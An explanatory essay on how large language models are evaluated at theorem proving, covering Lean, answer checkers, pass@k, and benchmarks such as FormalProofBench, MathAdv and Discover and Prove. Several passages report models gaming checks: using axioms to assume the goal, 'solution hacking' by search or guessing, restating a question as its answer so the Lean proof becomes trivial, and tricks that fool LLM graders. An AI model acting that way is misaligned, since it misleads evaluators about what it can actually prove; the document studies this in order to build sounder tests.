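# Evaluating theorem proving in large language models without depending on problem type or answer format

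## What does it mean to test a language model on theorem proving?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including formulas and computer code. Testing one on theorem proving means giving it a mathematical statement and judging whether its response proves that statement. A benchmark is a standard collection of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track their progress. Most mathematics benchmarks score only a final answer, such as a number, by comparing it with a stored one. Proofs are harder to score because one theorem can have many correct proofs and a wrong proof can look much like a right one.

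### Theorems and proofs

A theorem is a mathematical statement that has a proof. A proof is a finite chain of steps ending at the statement, where each step follows by logic from the theorem's hypotheses, from definitions and basic assumptions (axioms), or from something already proved. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

> **Theorem.** If n is a positive integer, then n(n+1) is not a perfect square.
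>
> **Proof.** Since n is positive, n² < n² + n = n(n+1) < n² + 2n + 1 = (n+1)².
> No perfect square lies strictly between the consecutive squares n² and (n+1)², so n(n+1) is not a perfect square.

For n = 3 the product is 12, which falls between 9 and 16. The proof shows that the same holds for every positive n. The assumption that n is positive is needed for the first inequality, which fails at n = 0. The theorem fails there too, because 0 × 1 = 0 = 0².

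The argument is old, and Barbeau, in *Consecutive Integer Products Close to Squares*, calls it perhaps the easiest before giving two others. The first uses the fact that n and n+1 have no common divisor except 1. If their product were a square, each of them would have to be a square, but two positive squares cannot differ by 1. (If u² − v² = 1, then (u − v)(u + v) = 1, which forces v = 0.) The second multiplies by 4. If n(n+1) were a square, 4n(n+1) would be one too, but 4n(n+1) = (2n+1)² − 1, so again two positive squares would differ by 1. Even this small theorem therefore has three proofs with little wording in common, and a grader that only compared a response with one stored proof would reject the other two.

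Checking cases is not a proof, however many cases there are. Barbeau gives the example of multiplying five consecutive integers, with n in the middle, and subtracting the product from the smallest perfect square that is at least as large. For n = 3 the difference is 121 − 120 = 1, and for n = 4 it is 729 − 720 = 9, both squares. The difference is a square for every n from 3 to 19, but not for n = 20. A model that tried the first thousand values of n and concluded that n(n+1) is never a square would be right, but it would not have proved the claim.

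### The same proof in Lean

The proof above is an informal proof, which means it is written in ordinary mathematical language for a human reader. Informal proofs rely on the reader to fill in what the writer leaves out. For example, Barbeau states the fact for "two consecutive integers" and omits "positive", but most readers supply the missing word without noticing.

A formal proof leaves no such room. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In principle a person could do this by hand, but the number of steps is so large that in practice a computer does it. Software for the purpose is called a proof assistant. Several exist, among them Rocq and Isabelle/HOL, but the one that matters most for testing AI is Lean, which Taylor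 (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as the most popular among mathematicians. In Lean 4, the current version, the example can take this form:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem consecutive_product_not_square (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) :
    ¬ ∃ t : ℕ, t * t = n * (n + 1) := by
  have lower : n * n < n * (n + 1) := by nlinarith
  have upper : n * (n + 1) < (n + 1) * (n + 1) := by nlinarith
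  exact Nat.not_exists_sq lower upper
```

The statement runs from the word `theorem` to the sign `:=`. It introduces a natural number n and a hypothesis, labelled `hn`, that n is greater than 0. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the hypothesis must be explicit. The conclusion, after the last colon, is that no natural number t has a square equal to n(n+1). Everything after `by` is the proof. Its first two lines establish the two inequalities of the informal proof, and `nlinarith` is a command that searches for a derivation of an inequality. The last line completes the proof by passing both inequalities to a lemma from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The lemma establishes that no perfect square lies strictly between m² and (m+1)².

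In Lean, every expression has a type, in roughly the sense that 3 has the type "natural number". *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, a 2026 introduction to Lean for engineers, explains the central idea that a statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A computer can therefore check a proof mechanically by checking that the expression has the claimed type. The part of Lean that does this is the kernel, which Lean's reference manual describes as a minimal program that only checks such expressions.

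People seldom write these expressions directly. They write tactics, which are commands like `nlinarith` that build pieces of the expression, and Lean shows what remains to be proved after each one. The kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself make Lean accept a false theorem.

The level of detail Lean requires can surprise a newcomer. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, gives the example of n + 0 = n and 0 + n = n, which nobody distinguishes on paper. In Lean, the first holds by the definition of addition, while the second needs a proof by induction, which shows that the equation holds for 0 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

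Formalizing much at that level requires a stock of earlier results, which Mathlib provides. As of September 2026, it held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). The kernel has checked each theorem, so a new proof can cite it much as a paper cites a textbook. Coretto notes that the kernel certifies that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses as written in the code, but a person has to judge whether the code expresses the intended theorem.

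### The four parts of an evaluation

Any test of theorem proving has a source of tasks, a form of response, a grader and a scoring rule. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process in machine learning as a sequence of dataset, answer key and grading, in which humans supply tasks whose correct answers they already know. A proof test can follow this process or change any of the four parts.

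*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), for example, contains 200 problems from textbooks and graduate qualifying exams. Six experienced Lean users translated the problems into formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each translation. Each task gives the model the problem in English and the matching Lean statement, with `sorry` where the proof should be. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and it lets the file compile with a warning. The model has to replace it with a Lean proof. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and collects its submission. This harness lets it search Mathlib and run Lean code for up to 40 turns before it submits.

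The grader is the Lean kernel, but the evaluators also reject any submission that contains the keyword `axiom` or the phrase `local instance`. A model could use either to get around the check, most simply by assuming what it was supposed to prove. A model's score is the share of the 200 problems it solves. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the study at 33.5 percent, or 67 problems, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5 percent. Those models are from late 2025, and the figures are now of historical interest.

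Because Ravi and colleagues used the Lean kernel as the grader, they could only include problems that Mathlib already had the definitions to state and the theorems to support. Of the 200 problems, 56 were in real analysis and 7 in linear algebra. A score of 33.5 percent therefore describes how a model did on these problems, in Lean, with these tools. The same model might score quite differently if asked for English proofs of the same problems, and the difference could come from the model's command of Lean, from the grader, or from both.

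### Grader errors and repeated attempts

A grader's false-positive rate is the share of invalid proofs that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. Suppose a grader reads 100 proofs, of which 40 are valid and 60 are not. If it accepts 6 of the invalid proofs, its false-positive rate is 6/60, or 10 percent. If it rejects 4 of the valid ones, its false-negative rate is 4/40, also 10 percent. It has then accepted 36 valid proofs and 6 invalid ones, so one accepted proof in seven is wrong. Unlike the false-positive rate, this share depends on the mix of valid and invalid proofs as well as on the grader. If a weaker model produced fewer valid proofs, a larger share of the accepted proofs would be wrong even if the grader's error rates stayed the same.

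False positives are a danger because invalid proofs often have true conclusions. Consider this argument for the example theorem: "Two positive squares never differ by 1, so n and n+1 cannot both be squares, and therefore their product is not a square." All three claims are true, but the last does not follow from the second, since 2 × 8 = 16 is a square although neither 2 nor 8 is. Barbeau's version is valid because it adds that n and n+1 have no common divisor except 1, and a hurried reader may not notice that this step is missing here. Ravi and colleagues prefer formal proofs because of this kind of error, where a plausible argument skips a case or cites a lemma that does not exist. They note that expert reviewers overlook such errors too.

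The kernel catches the gap, but it also rejects a response from a model that can produce the two-line proof and gets the Lean syntax wrong. Whether that counts as a false negative depends on what the test is for. The kernel is right to reject the submitted code, but the rejection doesn't show that the model cannot prove the theorem.

Scoring raises one more matter, the number of tries. A model usually produces a different response each time it runs, so evaluators often report pass@k: the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

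pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, a model has a 10 percent chance of success in one attempt and about a 65 percent chance in ten. Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate. They can run m attempts on a task (with m at least k), count the c successes, and work out the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the m would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for pass@10 is about 76 percent. They then average over the tasks. The 40 turns in FormalProofBench are something else. There the model sees Lean's error messages and repairs its work as it goes, and only the final submission counts, so the whole session is a single attempt.

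A score of this kind is only as reliable as its grader. If a grader accepts 5 percent of invalid proofs and its mistakes are independent, a model that never produces a valid proof has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one of 20 attempts accepted. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since a grader that misses a gap once will tend to miss it again, so the inflation may be smaller. Still, a false-positive rate that is tolerable for one attempt can ruin a comparison based on 20. Informal proofs also require somebody to find the valid one among the k attempts, whereas Lean's kernel identifies it automatically.

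### Format and format independence

A task's format is the form in which the evaluator poses the theorem and the model must respond. An evaluator could pose the same example theorem as a question with a number for an answer (how many positive integers n make n(n+1) a perfect square?), as a request for a written proof, or as a Lean statement with a `sorry` to replace. An evaluation framework is format-independent if its rules for posing theorems, judging responses and scoring them stay the same when the type of problem or the form of response changes. "The model proved the theorem" must mean the same thing whether the proof is in English or in Lean, though different software may grade each.

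### Where systems stand in late 2026

AI now proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. On 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). A test for systems this strong has to judge proofs that no one knew in advance.

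## What does a correct final answer show about proof?

A final-answer task requires only a result, so the grader doesn't have to judge a proof. The example theorem becomes the question "For how many positive integers n is n(n+1) a perfect square?" The correct answer is 0, and the grader only has to check whether the response gives that number.

### How software checks an answer

Math-Verify is an open-source answer checker from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its documentation, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes three steps for checking an answer. The program first searches the response for an answer, starting with the most specific text patterns and preferring the last match. It then converts the answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Finally, it compares that expression with the stored answer.

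A grader can extract the wrong answer from a response before it checks any mathematics. A response might end, "So there are 0 such n. (Allowing n = 0 would make it 1.)" An extractor that takes the last number in the text reads 1 and marks a correct response wrong. Evaluators therefore usually tell the model to put its answer in a marked place. For example, a parser in the machine-learning library PyTorch reads only the text between two answer tags. It compares answers symbolically if the computer has Math-Verify installed and otherwise compares them as strings of characters, so the same response can pass on one computer and fail on another.

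If the answer key is "0", string comparison rejects "zero". *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based checkers can reject, including f(x)=2x where the key had extra spaces and an interval ending in ∞ where the key had +∞. To avoid such errors, a grading script on Hugging Face first checks whether the strings match, then whether the answers are equal as numbers, and then whether they are equal as symbolic expressions. (n+1)² − n² and 2n+1 pass the last check because their difference simplifies to 0.

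Symbolic comparison can also misjudge answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of equivalent answers it can miss, 0.5π and 90°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". In the running example, "there are no such n" means the same as 0, but algebra cannot convert one into the other. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can err on problems with several answers, and that parsing the stored answer can change it.

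Huang and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of the answers that three popular rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and 22 percent on a harder dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so a checker of this kind can understate a better model's lead. Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard because of this problem, as it reported in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

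Instead of comparing answers symbolically, an evaluator can ask a language model whether the response agrees with the stored answer. Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) propose this replacement in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, after finding failures in two popular evaluation packages, Lighteval and SimpleRL. A model can recognize that "none" means 0, but it can also make mistakes that a rule-based checker would not. Huang and colleagues fooled every text-generating checker they tested, using tricks such as empty characters or garbled text in place of an answer.

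A matching model also has to know enough mathematics. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) reports that when Omni-Judge, a model built for this job, disagreed with another judge, experts found it wrong 96.4 percent of the time. A sensible compromise is to apply the rules first and use a model only to check the answers they reject. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this recovered about 3 percent more of the correct answers, and more than 98 percent of accepted answers were still right.

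### Correct answers without a proof

Even a checker that never errs gives full marks to a response that reads, "I tested every n from 1 to 1,000 and n(n+1) was never a square, so the answer is 0." It gives the same mark to a bare guess of 0, to the invalid argument that n(n+1) is not a square because n and n+1 cannot both be squares, and to the two-line proof.

A natural remedy is to choose a question whose answer is hard to guess. For instance: what is the sum of all positive integers n for which n(n+45) is a perfect square? The answer is 769, which nobody would guess. But a search up to 1,000 finds n = 3, 4, 15, 36, 80, 147 and 484, and adding them up gives full marks again. What the search lacks is a reason to stop at 1,000. A proof supplies one. If n(n+45) = m², then multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

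(2n + 45 − 2m)(2n + 45 + 2m) = 2025.

The two factors are positive whole numbers with product 2025, so their sum, 4n + 90, is at most 1 + 2025. This means n is at most 484. With that bound, the search becomes part of a valid proof.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They use "solution hacking" for reaching a correct answer by search, guessing or similar means at the step the problem was supposed to test. An exhaustive search does not count as hacking if the solution explains why the search is exhaustive. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had a panel of language models check them for hacks. Among answers that earned credit, the panel flagged 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1 percent for the much older GPT-4.1. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the rate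 rose from 2.2 percent on easy problems to 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

How far to trust these rates depends on the panel. Against expert labels on 300 solutions, it missed 39 percent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this only follows where hacks are common. At those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses once fewer than about 30 percent of solutions are hacks, so the figures for the best models could be too high. (The panel must raise far fewer false alarms on easy problems, or it could not have flagged only 2.2 percent there.)

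A second experiment depends less on the exact rates. Ren and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. On a hard set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6 to 37.3 percent, while the share of answers that were correct without shortcuts fell only from 41.2 to 35.2 percent. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers that had relied on shortcuts.

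A hack can still be a valid proof. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This proves the answer, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes. Ren and colleagues count it as a hack because it bypasses the number theory they wanted to test.

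### The measured gap

To find out how often a correct answer comes with a valid proof, someone has to read the proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov, et al., 2025) was the largest such effort of its time. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or in the last stages of national selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs by six language models. The proofs covered 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. For each proof, judges saw the problem, an official solution if there was one, the proof without the model's name, and a list of possible issues written by a language model that was told not to give a verdict. They then marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason.

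Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5 percent. Of all the proofs, 43 percent were correct. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

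One part of the corpus tests this gap with 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that scores only final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues asked the models for full solutions and had the judges grade the reasoning in those with correct answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8 percent of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 percent. Only 59.5 percent of o3's answers came with a correct proof. The two models had scored about the same on final answers, so a leaderboard based on answers alone would have hidden a large difference in proving ability.

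Those results are from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The 2026 version of *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level proof problems. Many have follow-up questions with final answers, so the same problem yields both a proof grade and an answer score. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 75 percent on the answers and gave complete solutions to an estimated 49 percent of the problems. The difference between these figures does not measure the gap between answering correctly and proving, because the first covers 40 problems and the second 62, with some grades filled in by a statistical model.

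The correlation between answer scores and proof grades is more informative, and it was a moderate 0.51. Inconsistent human grading must have lowered it somewhat, since two graders of the same solution chose the same mark on a four-point scale only 56.2 percent of the time. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that final answers are a useful proxy but that human grading gives a more refined picture. The gap between answers and proofs clearly persisted after the models of 2025, but nobody has repeated the earlier experiment on the same problems, so it is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed.

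### Rewriting a theorem as a question

IMProofBench also shows how a proof problem can be turned into questions with final answers. One of its tasks is to find a formula, valid for every g ≥ 2, for the number of stable graphs (certain labelled networks that come up in geometry) of genus g with exactly three edges. The follow-up questions are about the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000, and the answers are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276 respectively.

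The last number is large enough to rule out listing the graphs one by one, so a model needs some kind of formula, but it does not need to justify it. GPT-5 computed small cases and fitted a polynomial to them. This was legitimate because it had first derived the form of the formula from theory, and the human grader gave it full marks. A model that had only guessed the form could have produced the same three numbers.

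Other rewritings let a model answer correctly with only half of the argument. For example, an evaluator can rewrite the theorem that x² + y² ≥ 2xy for all positive x and y as a question asking for the largest c such that x² + y² ≥ cxy always holds. Trying x = y = 1 shows that c cannot exceed 2, and a model can stop there and answer 2. It has then not proved that 2 always works, which is the original theorem and follows from (x − y)² ≥ 0.

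Some theorems cannot be turned into useful questions with a final answer. "There are infinitely many primes" contains no unknown quantity to ask for, and neither does a theorem that two conditions are equivalent or that every object of some kind has a certain property. An evaluator can always ask whether the statement is true, but random guessing is right half the time, and the wording often reveals the answer. For example, a model could get full marks on a yes-or-no version of Fermat's Last Theorem by guessing yes, although the theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

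Benchmarks that grade final answers therefore cover only part of mathematics. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) requires every problem to have a unique closed-form solution. *LemmaBench* (2026), which grades proofs of lemmas from research papers, notes that two similar projects, RealMath and ArXivMath, include only statements whose answers a program can verify. A model could do well on all the problems that meet such requirements and still be weak on the rest of mathematics.

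### Benchmarks in Leipzig

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, most of them during a three-day workshop in May 2026. Each question needed a unique answer that a reader could not realistically guess in several tries. The rules excluded questions asking for proofs or for "necessary" or "sufficient" conditions. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five leading models had answered it correctly.

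The questions did not stay hard for long:

| | Stage 1 (May 13) | Stage 2 (May 22) | Stage 3 (June 2) | Stage 4 (September 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions no model had yet solved | 41 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Questions the best model solved | 44 | 75 | 88 | 91 |
| Attempts at each question | 1 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Models or settings tested | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The fall from 41 to 2 in three weeks reflects stronger models, more attempts and, for some models, access to web search and code. The publication of the questions in June may also have helped the September models somewhat. Even so, as Stump and colleagues acknowledge, exercises of this kind no longer challenge the best systems much.

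Nobody graded the reasoning, so we don't know how many of the answers the models could have proved. In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 44 questions correctly at least once, but it answered 19 of those correctly in at most 3 of 20 attempts. Checking answers against a key doesn't show whether these rare successes came from derivations or guesses. Contributors also found that several questions had only a few plausible answers, despite the rule against this.

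The answer keys also needed correcting. A review by language models flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and the removal of three questions. The contributors later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's. Stump and colleagues also cite a review by Epoch AI, a research organization, of its FrontierMath benchmark, which found errors in 42 percent of 350 problems. In physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six benchmarks it audited, and concluded that these benchmarks substantially understate what models can do. Errors like these lower a model's answer score, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel the effect of shortcuts, which raise the score above the model's proving ability.

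### When answer accuracy is a fair proxy

Answer keys are still worth keeping. Once someone has written a key, a program can grade any number of responses with almost no further effort. A rule-based checker gives the same verdict every time, and anyone with the key can repeat the test. Human graders also find answers easier to judge. In IMProofBench, they agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 66.7 percent of the time on whether the solution contained faulty logic.

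Confident wording also doesn't affect a rule-based checker, which only compares two numbers. Schmitt and colleagues observed that models often present a mistake confidently, for example by attributing a key step to a "well-known result". This may sway a human reader or an LLM grader.

A wrong answer is strong evidence too. A valid proof leads to the right answer, so if the key is sound and the checker reads the response correctly, a wrong answer means that the proof failed somewhere. For problems that have a final answer, this gives

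P(valid proof) = P(correct answer) × P(valid proof, given a correct answer).

Answer accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the rate of valid proofs. It ranks models fairly if the share of correct answers that come with valid proofs is about the same for each model, which was not the case for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That factor is likely to be high, and similar across models, when deriving the answer is easier than guessing or searching for it, as seems true of Ren and colleagues' easy problems. The type of answer probably matters too. Ren and colleagues found hacks in 16 percent of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and in 42 percent on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and suggest that formulas may be harder to search for than whole numbers. An evaluator can also estimate the factor directly by having experts read a sample of each model's correct responses, which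 takes much less work than grading everything. For theorems that have no answer version, a high answer score is at best indirect evidence, and the evaluator has to judge proofs.

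## How much does a score change when only the format changes?

A model might write a convincing English proof that n(n+1) is never a perfect square for positive n and still fail to prove the theorem in Lean. It may not know Lean well enough. It may have memorized the English proof, which is easy to find online, and be unable to prove the theorem in any other wording. Or it may lack some of the mathematics, leaving a gap that is easy to miss in the English proof but that Lean would not accept. A difference between two scores does not by itself favour any of these explanations. To choose between them, an experimenter has to keep the mathematics fixed and change only one thing about the presentation, which is hard.

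### The same problems as answers and as Lean proofs

The widest comparison is by Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) in *MathAdv*. They collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 fields and wrote Lean statements for 298. Where possible, they added a final-answer version and a multiple-choice question about which theorem or method would be most useful. For example, one problem asks for a proof of a formula for the average time a random walk takes to leave an interval. The final-answer version asks for the formula, and the multiple-choice version lists five results from probability theory, including the correct answer, the optional stopping theorem.

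| Model | Lean proofs (%) | Final answers (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base version | 1.3 | 25.9 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6 | 4.9 | 21.2 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are general-purpose models, while the others specialise in mathematics or Lean. GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-SFT tie on Lean proofs, but GPT-5.4 correctly answers 13 times as many of the final-answer questions. Goedel-Prover-SFT did barely better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, if they all have five options like the published example. Training can also move the scores in opposite directions. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 got much better at Lean proofs as its developers trained it on them, but it got worse at naming the relevant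 theorem.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can often solve a problem but cannot express the solution in Lean. That is plausible, but these scores don't establish it. A correct final answer needs no proof, so part of the gap may be the one between answering and proving. The two columns also cover different problems. The final-answer percentages fit a set of about 81 questions and the Lean percentages a set of 320. (Since only 298 problems have Lean statements, the Lean scores may count some of the others as failures, which would lower them slightly.)

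A second experiment in *MathAdv* gives better evidence because it keeps both the model and the Lean statements the same. GPT-5.4 had solved about 34 problems without tools. Yuan and colleagues then ran it inside Codex, a coding agent that let it check its code in Lean and search Mathlib, and it proved 21 of the problems it had failed. Most of the agents' proofs were short, and many depended on finding the right library theorem. GPT-5.4 therefore had enough mathematical ability for those 21 problems, but had lacked either practical access to Lean or enough attempts.

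They also gave four models an English hint taken from the correct multiple-choice answer. Two general-purpose DeepSeek models proved more theorems with the hint, but two versions of Goedel-Prover proved substantially fewer. A correct hint cannot take away mathematical knowledge, so Goedel-Prover probably did worse because the prompt no longer looked like the ones it was trained on.

### Hiding the answer

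Many Lean benchmarks start from problems with a final answer. A benchmark writer would normally put that answer in the theorem statement, so the question about n(n+45) from the previous section would become a request to prove that the sum is 769. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, call this Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the Lean file has two `sorry` placeholders, and the model has to replace one with the answer and the other with a proof that the answer is right.

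Liu and colleagues built a system in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open general-purpose model, finds the answer in English, checks its own reasoning and writes the answer into the statement. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised model, then makes up to 32 attempts to prove the resulting Easy Mode theorem. They tested the system on PutnamBench, whose problems come from an undergraduate competition, and on a Hard Mode version of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level problems.

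| | miniF2F (244 problems) | PutnamBench (660 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, Easy Mode | 215 | 43 |
| Two-part system, Hard Mode | 201 | 36 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, Hard Mode | 57 | 23 |

Hiding the answer lowered scores only slightly when a model good at finding answers worked on the problem first. GPT-OSS-120B found all 197 hidden answers in miniF2F and 293 of the 340 in PutnamBench. Goedel-Prover-V2 did far worse without this help, and the total scores understate the difference. The two models together solved 201 problems, but 33 of these were originally proof problems, with no answer to hide. If Goedel-Prover-V2 alone solved about as many of the original proof problems, it solved only about 24 of the problems with hidden answers, compared with 168 for the two models together.

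Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of training on files with two placeholders. But Goedel-Prover-V2 may also be bad at finding answers, as its relative Goedel-Prover-SFT was in *MathAdv*. An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the answer in the prompt and leaving both placeholders in the file. If the score recovered, the model's difficulty would be finding answers.

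The paper also reports that GPT-OSS-120B found 86 percent of PutnamBench answers, while formal provers solve less than 10 percent of the problems. As with *MathAdv*, this compares answering with proving as well as English with Lean. Nobody graded GPT-OSS-120B's English proofs, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to Lean.

The mathematics also sometimes differs between the two modes. In one problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad, the Easy Mode statement required a proof only that every solution lies in a certain range. The Hard Mode version also requires a proof that every number in the range is a solution. Hard Mode has its own loophole, because a model can repeat the question as its answer. If asked for the set of positive n for which n(n+45) is a square, it can enter that same description, which makes the proof trivial. Liu and colleagues found such proofs when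 they gave Goedel-Prover-V2 the Hard Mode files directly, and they removed the proofs by hand.

### Supplying part of the proof

Another way to vary a task is to give the model some of the argument. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) has two versions of each task, both based on Lean proofs of classical theorems. The first contains only the theorem, and the second adds earlier results from the original proof as hypotheses that the model may use. For the example theorem, the extra hypothesis could be that no perfect square lies strictly between m² and (m+1)².

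Three models that tied on the bare theorems differed a good deal in how much they improved when given the supporting results. With 64 attempts per theorem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 5.3 to 26.3 percent, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B from 5.3 to 12.3 percent, and Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B from 5.3 to 7.0 percent. A fourth model, Goedel-Prover-SFT, stayed at 3.5 percent. These percentages fit a set of 57 theorems, which would mean that DeepSeek went from proving 3 theorems to 15 and Kimina from 3 to 4.

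This changes the difficulty as well as the format, since deriving a theorem from given lemmas is easier than proving the lemmas too. The gain therefore measures how much mathematics the model lacked but could use when given it. Goedel-Prover-SFT's lack of gain is harder to interpret. The model may have been unable to use hypotheses in this form, or the remaining steps may still have been too hard.

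In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues tested models on 20 theorems from a collection of 110, using three modes. In the first, the model gets only the Lean statement. In the second, it also gets a complete proof in English, which supplies the mathematics but leaves the model to translate all of it into Lean. In the third, it gets a sketch made up of intermediate lemmas stated in Lean without proofs.

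Claude Opus 4.7 proved 8 of the 20 theorems from the bare statement, and 14 when it was also given either an English proof or a Lean sketch. It worked faster and more cheaply with the sketch, but if Lean had been its main difficulty, the sketch should also have raised its score more than the English proof did. For the extra theorems, Claude had mainly needed a plan for the proof, which it could then translate into Lean itself.

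Even so, its 8 out of 20 may understate its mathematical ability. DeepSeek v4 Pro eventually proved more than 14 theorems without help. Cao and colleagues observed that Claude worked quickly and stopped early when a proof became complicated, whereas DeepSeek kept searching for much longer. A harness that made Claude continue might have narrowed the gap. With only 20 theorems, differences of two or three could easily be due to chance.

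### General-purpose and specialised models

If Lean were only a notation, the best general reasoners should also write the best Lean proofs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, compared the two kinds of model while introducing a specialised one from the Chinese company Meituan. These are the percentages of problems solved with a budget of 32 attempts (ProofNet consists of undergraduate textbook exercises):

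| Model | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.6 | 35.0 | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.9 | 20.4 | 5.8 |
| **Specialised** | | | |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1 | 22.0 | 6.7 |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, no tools | 84.4 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, with Lean feedback and lemma sketches | 93.9 | 47.3 | 28.9 |

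Wang and colleagues conclude that general reasoning or coding ability does not readily lead to skill in formal proving. The miniF2F column supports this conclusion, but the other columns are less clear. On ProofNet, Claude Opus 4.5 beat every specialised model in the table except LongCat-Flash-Prover with tools. Wang and colleagues also warn that unreliable connections to the closed models may have distorted those models' scores.

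Ignorance of Lean's syntax does not explain the low scores. Within eight attempts, Gemini 3 Pro translated 90.8 percent of PutnamBench problems into Lean statements that compiled and that an LLM grader judged faithful, compared with 85.9 percent for a specialised translation model. But writing a proof takes more knowledge of Lean than writing a statement, such as which tactics work where and what Mathlib calls each lemma. Gemini's 1.2 percent on proofs could still be due to gaps in this additional knowledge.

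The largest difference on PutnamBench is within a single model, LongCat-Flash-Prover, whose score rose from 4.9 to 28.9 percent when it could test its code in Lean and split a proof into lemmas. Scores from different harnesses are therefore weak evidence of which kind of model is better.

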